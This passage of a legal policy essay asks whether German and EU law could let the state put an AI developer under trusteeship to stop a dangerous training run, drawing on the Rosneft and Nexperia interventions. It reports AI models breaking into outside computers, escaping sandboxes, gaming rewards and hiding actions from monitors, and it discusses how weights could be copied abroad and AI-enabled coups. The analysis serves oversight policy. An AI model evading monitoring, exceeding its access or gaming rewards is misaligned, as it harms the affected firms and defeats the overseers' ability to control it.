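The trusteeship explains only some of Schwedt's problems. The town also complained that it had no land to offer. The planned expansion of the pipeline from Rostock, which would have made Schwedt less dependent on Russia's goodwill, had stopped by July 2026. That project needed federal money and the Commission's approval no matter who held Rosneft's shares. State ownership would have made it easier for the government to put money into the companies, as it did at SEFE, but Schwedt would still have had other owners and too little crude.

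Waiting was reasonable in the autumn of 2022 because the refinery urgently needed new suppliers, and a trusteeship was enough to win Poland's help without putting the Kazakh deliveries at risk. The argument for waiting weakened each time Rosneft missed a deadline to sell, and again once the Kazakh oil had stopped anyway.

The Energy Security Act still allows expropriation where a trusteeship could only work by becoming permanent, which is close to what has happened at Rosneft Deutschland. But the government has praised the new order for giving Schwedt certainty, so to expropriate the company it would have to argue that the order is not enough.

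## Late 2026: whether German law would allow the same against an AI developer

As of late 2026, German law does not allow the economics ministry to put an ordinary AI developer under trusteeship. Section 17 of the Energy Security Act covers only energy companies, and section 6a of the Foreign Trade Act covers only companies subject to the EU's ban on business with certain Russian firms. Other laws let German or European authorities prohibit particular acts, such as selling a model or sending it abroad, but the owner keeps its voting rights.

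Suppose a limited company in Berlin is training an advanced general-purpose model in a German data centre. A US parent company founded the Berlin company and owns all its shares. Several employees write to the economics ministry that an unfinished version of the model broke into another firm's computers during a test, although it was not authorised to leave the company's own systems. They attach the logs and add that the managers intend to continue training.

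### Section 17 and the energy requirement

The company fails nearly every condition of section 17, in the text published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz:

| Condition | The Berlin company | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| It operates critical infrastructure in the energy sector, directly or through affiliates | It trains AI models and buys its electricity | No |
| Without a trustee, it will probably not do its part in supplying energy | It supplies no energy | No |
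| Its failure would threaten the security of supply | Nobody would lose heating or fuel if it closed | No |
| No milder measure would work equally well | An order to stop the training run might | Doubtful |

The energy requirement alone rules out using section 17 against an AI developer. A large data centre can be critical infrastructure, but it belongs to the information technology sector, which the section does not cover.

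Some AI developers may meet the first condition by accident. If the Berlin company's group built a large gas-fired power station for its data centre, the company would operate energy infrastructure through an affiliate. The order would still fail, because the Bundesverwaltungsgericht held in the Rosneft case that the concrete danger must concern the company's own contribution to the energy supply (paragraphs 33 and 48). The company would make that contribution as long as the power station kept running, regardless of how its model behaved.

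Logs showing the model probing the control systems of an electricity grid would not be enough either. The energy supply might then be in danger from an attack, but section 17 requires the danger to come from the company's failure to fulfil its role in that supply.

Evidence would be the ministry's smallest problem, because computer logs of an actual break-in would be stronger than some of the confidential emails it relied on in the Rosneft case.

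### Why a power to continue a business is a poor basis for closing one

Parliament could add AI developers to section 17, but the ministry could then take control only if a developer was about to stop providing its service, for example because its bank had closed its accounts. Danger from the service itself would not be grounds for taking control.

The trustee's task would also conflict with the ministry's aim, because section 17 requires the trustee "in particular" to work towards continuing the business. The Leipzig judges treated continuation as a duty, and they upheld the section partly because the trustee's powers are limited to what that duty requires (paragraph 36). A government lawyer could argue that "in particular" leaves room for other tasks, including a shutdown, but that reading would remove the limit and so weaken the case that the section is constitutional.

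Rosneft accused the ministry of using the trusteeship for a hidden purpose, and it lost because the ministry's papers showed a real effort to keep the companies running. In the Berlin case, the papers would show that officials wanted the training to stop, which would give the developer the evidence of misuse that Rosneft lacked.

A partial stop would be easier to defend. The trustee of a refinery may shut down a leaking unit to save the rest of the plant, and a trustee at an AI developer could probably end a training run that exposed the company to ruinous damages claims. But the trustee would have to justify the decision by the company's interests, and so would have little basis for withdrawing a dangerous model that was also its most profitable product.

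German law also lets the state shut down dangerous installations without taking over the shareholders' voting rights. Section 19 of the Atomic Energy Act allows the supervisory authority to order a nuclear plant to suspend operation. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, German states ordered the oldest reactors to shut down for three months. The energy company RWE obeyed, then sued over its plant at Biblis. In 2013 the higher administrative court in Kassel ruled the Biblis order unlawful, partly because the state of Hesse had not given RWE a proper hearing. The state can therefore stop a dangerous activity quickly, but it may later lose in court if it acts too hastily.

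### Sections 4 and 6 of the Foreign Trade Act

Section 4 of the Foreign Trade Act lets the government restrict foreign trade by ordinance to protect interests such as public security. Section 6, the basis of the April 2022 order over Gazprom Germania, lets the ministry do so in a single case. Both apply to dealings with other countries. A German company that trains a model in a German data centre does not engage in foreign trade merely because its owner is American, so neither section is a sound basis for prohibiting the training run.

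The ministry could probably forbid the company to send the model's weights to its parent. The act treats sending software and technology electronically to a country outside the EU as an export, and a model that has already broken into another firm's computers is a plausible danger to public security. This power is the closest existing one to what the German trustee did with Rosneft's cash. The order would expire within six months unless an ordinance replaced it. It would work only if people obeyed it, because the ministry could punish someone who sent the file but could not get the file back.

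Taking over the parent's votes under section 6 would be much riskier. In April 2022, Tietje doubted that the section allowed a trusteeship, even though the ministry could point to an unnotified purchase and a breach of the voting ban. Here the parent founded the company itself, and German investment screening covers acquisitions, so the ministry would have no purchase to examine and no suspended votes to cite.

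If the American company had bought the Berlin developer without telling the ministry, the ministry might be able to follow the April 2022 order closely. Since 2021, the list of sensitive businesses in section 55a of the Foreign Trade Ordinance has included developers of certain AI products, among them products that can carry out cyberattacks automatically. If the Berlin model was one of those products, the purchase would have no legal effect until the ministry cleared it, though Tietje's objection would still apply.

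### Section 6a and the Russian parent

Section 6a now expressly allows the ministry to place companies outside the energy sector under trusteeship. The *Gesetz zur Anpassung von Straftatbeständen und Sanktionen bei Verstößen gegen restriktive Maßnahmen* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) limits this power to German companies subject to one particular EU ban on business. According to the Bundestag, the committee that added the section described the new rules as meant for European subsidiaries of Russian parents. The power would not cover the Berlin company if its parent were American, Chinese or Indian, whatever its model had done.

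The answer could change completely if the developer's parent were a Russian state company on the EU's list. If the developer also counted as a sensitive business under section 55a, the ministry would only have to show that an interest such as public security would be in concrete danger without a trusteeship. The ministry could skip the hearing if a warning would endanger the purpose of the order.

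Section 6a also has no equivalent of the duty to keep the business running. As worded, it would let the trustee tell the managers to end the training run. This is the closest German law comes to a trusteeship that can stop an AI developer, but the companies it covers are unlikely to train advanced models. Until a trustee took over, the EU ban would make it hard for them even to rent a data centre.

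Ordinary police law may be more useful in the first hours. Berlin's general police act lets the authorities take the measures needed to avert a concrete danger to public security in an individual case. They could try to order the company to disconnect the model from the internet, or even to pause the run. But such general clauses exist for unforeseen emergencies. Courts expect Parliament itself to regulate severe and lasting restrictions, so a police order could more easily keep a model offline for a weekend than for six months.

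### The European Commission's powers

Only the European Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models in the EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024. It has had this power since 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can demand documents and evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary.

Article 93 then lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million.

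These measures suit a model that is already on sale. They work less well against a developer that would rather pay a fine than comply, because the Commission cannot replace the developer's managers or carry out the withdrawal itself. By contrast, the trustee at Rosneft Deutschland could dismiss a managing director who ignored an instruction.

The Berlin model is still in training, and the act gives no clear power to stop it at this stage. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for development before then. The powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model apply only if customers can obtain it.

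The Commission could still press a company that plans to sell a model to manage risks during training. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the act's threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends. The rules for such models also mention risks from their development, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines count a model's life cycle from the start of its main training run. Using these rules to order the company to stop the run would be a bold reading, and the company could challenge it in the EU courts.

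### The Federal Network Agency as AI supervisor

The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), the trustee in both energy cases, is also the German authority under the AI Act. The Bundestag adopted the implementing law on 11 June 2026 and the Bundesrat approved it on 10 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). The agency took on the role on 29 July (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026) and also became Germany's single point of contact and complaints office for the act.

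The Bundesnetzagentur's new powers over AI have little to do with trusteeship. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) applies to AI systems, meaning working products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, which are the trained components inside such products. The agency shares supervision of AI systems with other authorities. The financial regulator BaFin supervises many systems used by banks and insurers, product safety authorities supervise AI connected with the products they already oversee, and the federal states supervise systems used by their own public bodies.

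If an AI system presents a risk, the market surveillance authority can require its operator to correct it or take it off the market, and can prohibit it if the operator does not act in time. These powers might help if the Berlin company were selling a dangerous product, but they would not give the agency control over an unfinished model. Where one company develops both the model and the product, the AI Office has supervisory powers over the product too.

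The employees could complain to the Federal Network Agency, which must pass on complaints that another German authority should handle. They would probably do better to write to the AI Office, which has had a whistleblower channel since November 2025. Either way, officials would learn of the danger before they had a clear power to stop the training.

### What a new statute would need

Germany could pass a law for this case, but EU law limits what it could contain. According to the AI Act's first recital, the regulation prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it expressly permits them to. Germany still has some room, because the act does not affect member states' powers over national security and does not regulate most development before a model is on the market. A German law would be legally safest if it dealt with serious dangers to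 security during training and left the supervision of models on the market to the Commission.

The federal parliament would also need the constitutional power to pass such a law, since general danger prevention belongs to the states. For section 17, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht accepted a federal law because different energy rules in each state would have harmed the economy as a whole (paragraph 30). The same argument is plausible for AI developers, who could move a training run from Brandenburg to Bavaria if each state had its own rules.

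The judges considered section 17 precise enough partly because it refers to existing definitions of critical infrastructure and affiliated companies (paragraph 32). An AI statute could likewise define the companies it covers by referring to the AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. On 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run would pass this threshold after about 29 days. Unless the statute also covered planned runs, the authority would have to wait about a month before it could act.

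It should also cover anyone who can decide whether the run continues, much as the court's broad definition of "operator" did for refineries. For an AI developer, that might include the parent company and the data centre's owner. The number of operations in a run is only a rough guide to danger, so the statute would need a way to add smaller models with dangerous abilities and exempt large ones that prove harmless.

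**The danger test.** Parliament could use the term "concrete danger", which the court found sufficiently clear, but it would have to specify the harm more carefully. The court accepted a low probability of harm in the Rosneft case because the Federal Constitutional Court had recognised a secure energy supply as a public interest of the highest rank (paragraph 51). There is no comparable ruling on protecting society from advanced AI in general.

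The statute should instead protect interests that courts rank very highly, above all life and health. The Leipzig judges noted that the state must protect both, and that a fuel shortage would have endangered ambulance and fire services (paragraph 102). A model that could disable hospitals' computers would raise the same concern.

A general fear that AI may become uncontrollable would not be enough, because the court required more than a bare possibility of harm. Officials can use the break-in at another firm as a factual basis for a prediction, but they would still have to explain how it could lead to something much worse. The statute could help by listing typical warning signs, such as an unauthorised attack or a model trying to copy itself to outside computers. If officials only suspected a danger, they should be able to inspect the model and pause the run for a few days while experts examined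 it.

Parliament could also act on less certain evidence. In 2010 the Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops even though scientists had not settled their long-term effects. But a rule that requires every grower to take precautions is easier to justify than an order that removes one company from its owner's control.

The Leipzig court rejected separate orders to Rosneft as a milder alternative to trusteeship, partly because no statute allowed them (paragraph 99). A new AI law would presumably allow such orders, which would weaken the case for a trusteeship. The ministry would have to explain why it could not order the data centre to stop the run. It might be able to do so if the managers had already restarted a run in secret or hidden copies of the weights. The law should therefore begin with inspections and stop orders, and allow a trusteeship where these have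 failed or would clearly come too late.

The six-month limit was essential to the 2023 judgment, but six months may be too long for AI. A model kept off the market for that long may lose most of its value to newer competitors, while an idle refinery would still be usable. An initial order of perhaps 30 days, with new evidence required for each extension, would be easier to justify. To prevent repeated extensions like Rosneft's, the law could set a maximum total period, after which the state must return the voting rights or expropriate the owner with compensation.

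Rosneft waited five months for a judgment, with the order still in force, even though only one court heard its case. If an order against an AI developer lasted 30 days, the owner would need at least a provisional decision within days, from judges who could examine the model's test results in private.

Under the act, a trustee's decisions stand even after a successful lawsuit, and this rule would need an exception. A court can leave a loan contract in force and award the owner damages, but it cannot restore a model that the trustee has deleted. The trustee should have to store the weights securely until the court rules, unless keeping them is too dangerous.

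The law could allow the authority to skip the hearing if a warning might lead the owner to copy the weights abroad. Given the Biblis judgment, it would be wise to require a full hearing immediately after the authority acts.

In the Rosneft case, the ministry could leave compensation for later because the court considered losing voting rights for six months a reasonable burden. Shutting down a private developer's only product may be an unreasonable burden unless the owner is paid. The authority would then have to decide, when it issued the order, whether the owner is entitled to compensation, even if experts calculated the amount later (paragraph 37). The law could reduce or exclude payment if the company had caused the danger by ignoring safety rules.

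A statute that let inspectors search offices or read customers' conversations with a model would also restrict the constitutional rights to the home and to private communications, and it must expressly name those rights. Section 17 did not have to name the rights it restricts (paragraph 31), because it mainly affects property and business freedom.

### The rights of a private owner

Rosneft was in a weak constitutional position because it is based abroad and has state shareholders. A developer owned by private investors in Germany or another EU country would be in a stronger one. It could invoke its rights to property and to do business, and perhaps also the freedom of research, which the constitution protects especially strongly. The Leipzig court said that even such a company would have to accept a trusteeship in Rosneft's situation (paragraph 103), but the state would have to justify the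 burden in full and possibly pay compensation.

In 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled on complaints by E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall against the law that ended nuclear power in Germany. It held that closing the reactors early was not an expropriation, because the state had acquired nothing. It still required compensation for some wasted investments and lost production rights, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion. A law that made a developer delete its weights would probably be treated the same way. If the state took the weights for its own use, that would be much closer to expropriation.

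As a private company based in Germany, the Berlin company can generally invoke constitutional rights even though its owner is American. But a trusteeship takes the voting rights from the parent, which, like Rosneft's Moscow company, could not rely on the German property guarantee because it is based outside the EU. The parent could still ask a court whether the ministry had followed the statute. It could also invoke the European Convention on Human Rights and a 1954 treaty between Germany and the United States that requires compensation when either state takes property from the other's investors.

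Meanwhile, the trustee would control the Berlin company and could tell its new managers not to sue. While the Federal Network Agency controlled Rosneft's two German subsidiaries, they withdrew their claims. A fair statute would let the dismissed managers sue in the company's name and use its money to pay for lawyers.

### Should the state have such a power?

California's bill SB 1047 came close to this kind of power, though it would not have transferred shareholders' votes to a trustee. It would have required developers of the largest models to have a way to shut them down completely before starting to train them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large and expensive models whether or not they were used in risky settings, while smaller models could be just as dangerous. Developers of open models had also complained that they could not shut down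 copies on other people's computers.

In September 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill for a federal programme to test advanced AI. The programme would also have drawn up options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. The bill provided only for studying state control, whereas a minister in the Berlin case would have to decide on it within days.

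The best argument for passing a law in advance is that time would be short in an emergency. In 2022 Parliament needed 24 days to create section 17, and the ministry could act before then only because Gazprom Germania had been bought without notification and the voting ban had then been breached. An AI developer might not break any rule before its model became dangerous. A law passed during the emergency would probably also be worse, with less thought given to courts and compensation.

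Companies could respond to a strict German law by training their models elsewhere, since a developer can rent computing power in another country much more easily than Rosneft could move a refinery. The ministry might then have no dangerous training runs to stop in Germany and no influence over those abroad. This is a reason to make the law narrow or to adopt a common European one. It is a weaker reason to have no emergency power at all, since companies already build chemical plants and laboratories in countries whose authorities can close them.

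The greater danger is that a government would misuse this power. It could exaggerate a risk to gain control of a company that had criticised it, or take over a model to use it for surveillance. The Rosneft trusteeship also shows how hard it can be to give up control once officials depend on it. A statute could forbid the trustee to use the model for the state's own purposes, and could require an independent body to confirm the danger before each extension. Under the German AI law, a three-member chamber at the Federal Network Agency already supervises AI systems in areas such as policing and border control, and may not take instructions from anyone. It could serve as a pattern for such a body, but its members are the agency's president and vice-presidents, so if the same agency were the trustee, they would be judging their own work.

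## Late 2026: what a trustee could and could not stop at an AI developer

Suppose the Bundestag has passed the necessary law and the trusteeship order over the Berlin company is lawful. The Federal Network Agency now holds all the voting rights, the American parent still owns the shares, and the training run is still going.

### The first day

The agency would begin with a shareholder resolution replacing the managing director. This takes effect at once within the company, but outsiders who have not heard of the change may still rely on the old entry in the commercial register. The agency would therefore have to notify the bank, the data centre and any cloud providers the same morning. Otherwise a provider might carry out the old director's instruction to send the files abroad.

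The new director should secure the model's files before ending the training run. A sudden stop alerts every engineer with access, and copying the files takes little time. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of ten gigabits a second can transfer in about 27 minutes.

The director would therefore have someone cut the computing cluster's outside connections, then withdraw log-ins and access keys, and only then end the run. This is easier at a company that already restricts access. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, began a company-wide security effort in April 2026. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company set its clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights.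 At a company without such controls, the new director would have to find every connection first, without yet knowing whom to trust.

In an international group, the parent often runs one log-in system for all its companies. If the Berlin company uses one, administrators in California could lock out the new director and let the old one back in. The trustee would need administrator accounts that work without the parent, or a technician in the data centre who can unplug the network cables. With the cables out, the run might continue for a few hours, but nobody could send the files anywhere.

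Freezing payments is less urgent at an AI developer than it was at Rosneft Deutschland, where the ministry feared for €1.8 billion in cash. The developer's model is probably worth more than its bank balance, and a complete freeze would be dangerous. A company that rents 10,000 chips at €2 an hour each owes about €480,000 a day. If it stops paying, the data centre could switch off the machines and eventually delete the data on them, including the evidence. The director should block transfers to the parent but keep paying wages and the bills for storage and power.

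Ending the run requires an engineer. The software that manages large runs often restarts them automatically from the last saved copy after a failure, so switching off some of the machines may cause only a short interruption. The engineer has to cancel the run, disable the automatic restart and check that nobody has scheduled the same run under another name. The company's staff may also be using earlier versions of the model as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and those agents may hold passwords too.

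### What stopping involved at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their own training in 2026, and their accounts describe how much work this took for people who knew the systems well.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, but had to examine each workload before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success on practice tasks) on its latest models intended for release.

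OpenAI never stopped everything. It continued smaller training runs to study the models' behaviour while its largest planned run was on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and still held back some smaller experiments. Safety research was among the first work to move to the new, more secure systems. A trustee who ordered a total stop would have shut down that research too.

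Another pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training its most capable models on 1 October.

Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside computers. The company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, reinforcement learning in its riskier training environments. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still awaiting human review.

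In February, after its model Mythos Preview showed signs of gaming its rewards, Anthropic had also discarded three days of training and continued from an earlier saved copy. A trustee could do the same if the Berlin model had become dangerous only recently, but would have to keep the old copies, which an owner would need to resume training elsewhere.

These pauses relied heavily on insiders. When OpenAI's monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, but the rule works only if they follow it. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings from monitoring software as false alarms, and flawed training environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

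Independent checks help but have limits. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, tested OpenAI's internal systems and found, among other weaknesses, a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when The Straits Times published its report in October.

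Governments also depend on insiders for information. In August, OpenAI delayed the release of its model Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. A White House official said that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In the Berlin example, the ministry knows about the break-in only because employees wrote to it.

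### The first week

The new director's hardest task after the first day would be keeping the right people. Employees may resign, and those who hold shares or options in the American parent could lose money by helping the trustee. The parent could also offer them jobs elsewhere. The trustee could pay bonuses to those who stay, but it would have to choose carefully whom to keep, because the engineers who understand the model best are also the most able to copy it.

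The agency could leave Gazprom Germania's old managing director in office for nine weeks with little risk, because he could not easily take gas contracts with him. The director of an AI developer might be able to copy the model weights, so the agency would do better to dismiss the director at once, keep the engineers, and require two people to approve every access to the weights.

The engineers and outside experts would then have to check what had stopped. The data centre's electricity meters would show whether thousands of chips were still working, and storage logs might show who had copied the weights and when. The engineers and experts would also have to look for any access the model still had to other companies' computers. This can be a large task. After the July incident, OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

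The trustee would also have to decide whether to keep serving any customers who use an older, safer model. Their payments would help fund wages and storage. If the trustee withdrew that model too, the company would depend on the state within weeks.

By the end of the week the agency could be fairly sure that the run had ended, but it could not rule out that a copy of the weights had left before the order.

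### How fast the state has acted

The German cases show roughly how long a ministry needs to act. The Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) established the dates for Rosneft from the ministry's file.

| Case | What the interval covers | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Gazprom Germania | From Gazprom's public notice to the order | 3 days |
| Rosneft's companies | From the first memo weighing a trusteeship, on 25 March 2022, to the signed order | 173 days |
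| Rosneft's companies | From the first warning about cash, on 15 August 2022, to the signed order | 30 days |
| OpenAI's monitoring | From an urgent alert to the expected pause, unless staff rule out a real breach | 30 minutes |
| A two-terabyte model | Copying it over a ten-gigabit connection | about 27 minutes |

The ministry spent many of the 173 days waiting for the chancellor's instructions because of the Nord Stream 1 gas pipeline, so the figure is an overestimate of the ministry's own delay. The 30 days are a better guide to an AI case because they measure how long officials took to act on confidential reports from inside a company.

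A parent company could copy a model within any of these intervals. In the three days the ministry needed for Gazprom Germania, someone could have copied the two-terabyte model about 160 times.

Secrecy can partly make up for this, because a ministry that prepares for 30 days without the owner's knowledge may still find the files where it expects them. But Rosneft's companies had known since July that a trusteeship was possible. An AI company with the same warning could copy the files to its parent as a routine backup, and that would be lawful unless the ministry had already forbidden the export.

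### Copies, parents and rented chips

Rosneft could take money out of its German companies or stop sending them oil, but it could not move the Schwedt refinery or run a copy of it in Moscow. The parent of the Berlin company, however, may have had a copy of the model since the first day of training. If so, the trustee would stop the German run, and the parent could resume it in Texas from the last saved copy, having lost perhaps a few days.

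The trustee's authority also covers only the Berlin company and the companies it owns. The trustee cannot order the American parent to delete a file, even one the parent received from the Berlin company.

This would matter less if the parent depended on Berlin for something it could not get elsewhere, such as the researchers. But a parent that owns the model's intellectual property and only pays its German company to do the training could withdraw the company's licence. The trustee would then still have the employees, but no right to use the work they had done.

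Chips are a third difficulty, because the developer may rent them in another country. What the trustee could reach would then depend mainly on whose name is on the contract:

| Where the model is | Could the trustee stop it? |
|---|---|
| In a German data centre, under the Berlin company's contract | Yes, with help from an engineer or the data centre |
| In a foreign data centre, under the Berlin company's contract | Probably, if the provider recognises the new director |
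| In any data centre, under the parent's contract | Not by using the votes |
| On customers' own computers | No |

The state needed suppliers to keep working with Rosneft Deutschland, but to end an AI developer's training run, it would benefit from the data centre's operator refusing to serve the developer. Ordering the operator directly to stop might be faster than taking over the developer, and the data centre, like the refinery, cannot be moved.

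### Which developers are in Germany

Germany has no company that trains models at the level of OpenAI or Anthropic. Its best-known candidate, Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, gave up developing the most advanced models and turned to software that helps governments and businesses use AI. It reported less than €1 million in revenue for 2023 (Marchandon, 2026, *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market*, Reuters). On 16 September 2026 it signed an agreement to merge with Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models.

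The merger was in its final stages in mid-November, according to BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026). The combined company will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and a research office in Heidelberg. Digital Magazin's *Cohere* (2026) lists Nvidia and the Canadian government among its investors. If Germany put Cohere's German company under trusteeship, it would control the Berlin and Heidelberg offices but not the Canadian parent company. It would also be acting against a friendly government's investment.

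Withdrawing Cohere's models from use would also be difficult because the company designs its Command models to run inside customers' own computing environments. A trustee could stop new deliveries and updates but could not switch off what a bank or ministry had already installed.

The German government has so far tried to bind Cohere through a shareholding rather than a trusteeship. In November 2026 it confirmed that it would buy a stake for a symbolic one euro (dpa-AFX, *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere*, 2026). The stake comes with extensive special rights, and Cohere promises to protect jobs, research and investment in Germany. The reported terms are meant to keep the company growing in Germany, and none of them would let the government stop a training run.

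This could change if large data centres open in Germany. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl and is a major investor in Cohere, is spending €11 billion to €13 billion on a German campus for up to 100,000 AI chips. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Chip counts are a crude comparison because newer chips do more work, but a campus of this size could probably host a very advanced training run. A German company would then operate the machines, even if a foreign company owned the model.

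### Nexperia as a test

The closest test of such an intervention at a technology company began in September 2025 at Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands. Nexperia makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics and belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. Wingtech's controlling shareholder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive, and the Dutch government feared that he would move Nexperia's technology and production to China.

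On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which lets ministers give orders to owners of goods to keep those goods available in an emergency. No minister had used it since it came into force in 1952, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The order prohibited changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities and personnel for one year. Ordinary production could continue (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025).

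The minister's order froze the company, but a court put someone new in charge. The Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes about how companies are run, held a closed hearing the day after the order, according to DutchNews.nl's *Minister to brief parliament on "historic" takeover at Nexperia* (2025). It found well-founded reasons to doubt the way Nexperia was being managed. It suspended Zhang and transferred the votes in 99 of the holding company's 100 shares to an independent administrator, as All About Industries' *Netherlands orders oversight of Nexperia* reports. This very closely resembled a German trusteeship, except that judges chose the person who would vote.

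The intervention worked quickly at Nexperia's headquarters in Nijmegen, but not at its Chinese subsidiaries. They stopped following instructions from headquarters that October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). Nexperia accused them of refusing to pay for wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips, and of opening bank accounts without permission. The administrator had the votes to dismiss the Chinese managers, but nobody in China would enforce the decision.

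China also restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The head of Nexperia's Chinese unit said in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) that the plant in Dongguan had handled about 70 per cent of the company's shipments, so carmakers soon had trouble getting chips. After talks, China eased the restrictions, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended the order. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) called the Chinese measures a show of goodwill and the suspension a constructive step. Nexperia still had to inform the minister of certain transfers, according to *Government intervention* by the law firm Loyens & Loeff.

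Wingtech did not get its votes back, because the Enterprise Chamber controlled them. In February 2026 the court ruled that its own measures would last as long as its investigation of Nexperia, according to IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026).

In May Wingtech went to court in China to demand about 8 billion yuan, more than €1 billion, from Nexperia, related companies and three executives. In August a court in Dongguan froze stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029. Wingtech's own sales in the first half of 2026 fell by more than 90 per cent from a year earlier, and its auditor could not verify 57 per cent of its assets, most of them in Nexperia companies that Wingtech could not access.

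Wingtech and the court-appointed officials were still in dispute in November 2026. Wingtech said the officials wanted outside investors to take control of everything except the Chinese companies, and called this expropriation. The officials denied trying to expropriate anyone or divide the company. On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber allowed the officials to approach investors and ordered Wingtech not to interfere, as Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports. The chamber also told Wingtech to withdraw two claims in China.

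Most of these duties carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €100 million each and €300 million in total. A daily fine would therefore reach its limit after 20 days, after which continued violation would add nothing to it. Wingtech announced an appeal and said the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* in the state-owned newspaper Global Times.

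After the split, the Chinese units lost their European wafers and spent much of the following year qualifying Chinese suppliers, but the plant in Dongguan was working again by September 2026. This is the most worrying part when considering how to stop an AI developer, because a foreign subsidiary with a copy of a model's weights would have no wafers to replace. If it had access to enough chips, it could continue running the model the same day.

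Nexperia is an imperfect comparison. The Dutch government wanted the company to keep producing, so losing the Chinese plants hurt, whereas a state that wants a company to stop would not mind losing some of its output. China also had unusual power over the supply of a product that European factories needed immediately. An American parent might also get help from its own government, perhaps through limits on chips or cloud services, but this is speculation.

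### Would state control help?

One argument for state control is that a pause otherwise depends on the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic paused voluntarily and decided themselves when to resume. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its control over them, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026. A managing director whose investors expect the next model cannot easily wait while competitors carry on. A trustee has no shares in the company, so can accept the delay.

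A trustee who sees the test results can also end a dangerous training run and let the safety research continue. The Leipzig judges thought a trusteeship over Rosneft's companies would work better than separate orders from outside, and the same advantage applies to an AI developer. The developer stays intact, so its owner can get it back if the danger turns out to be smaller than officials feared.

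This argument holds only if the trustee understands what it sees. The Federal Network Agency found an experienced energy manager for Gazprom Germania within four days. Far fewer people can judge whether an advanced model is safe to train further, and most of them work for the developers. A trustee that depends on the old staff may approve whatever they propose, while one that distrusts them may stop harmless work and miss a dangerous training run.

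The more basic objection is that stopping one company may achieve little. If the parent has a copy of the model, then having just lost its subsidiary, it may be running the model again within days where the German authorities cannot see it. Even if the parent has no copy, competitors will continue their own work. Anthropic distinguishes between one company slowing its work and the whole industry doing so, and argues that an industry-wide slowdown requires verifiable coordination between governments and companies. A German trusteeship could enforce such an agreement against a company in Germany, but it could not replace the agreement.

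If a trustee secured a powerful model for the state, the state could misuse it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, because the group would no longer need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. They worry that heads of government, as well as company executives, could do this. A minister who could dismiss a developer's managers overnight, without a hearing, would have an easier route to such a model than one who had to buy access.

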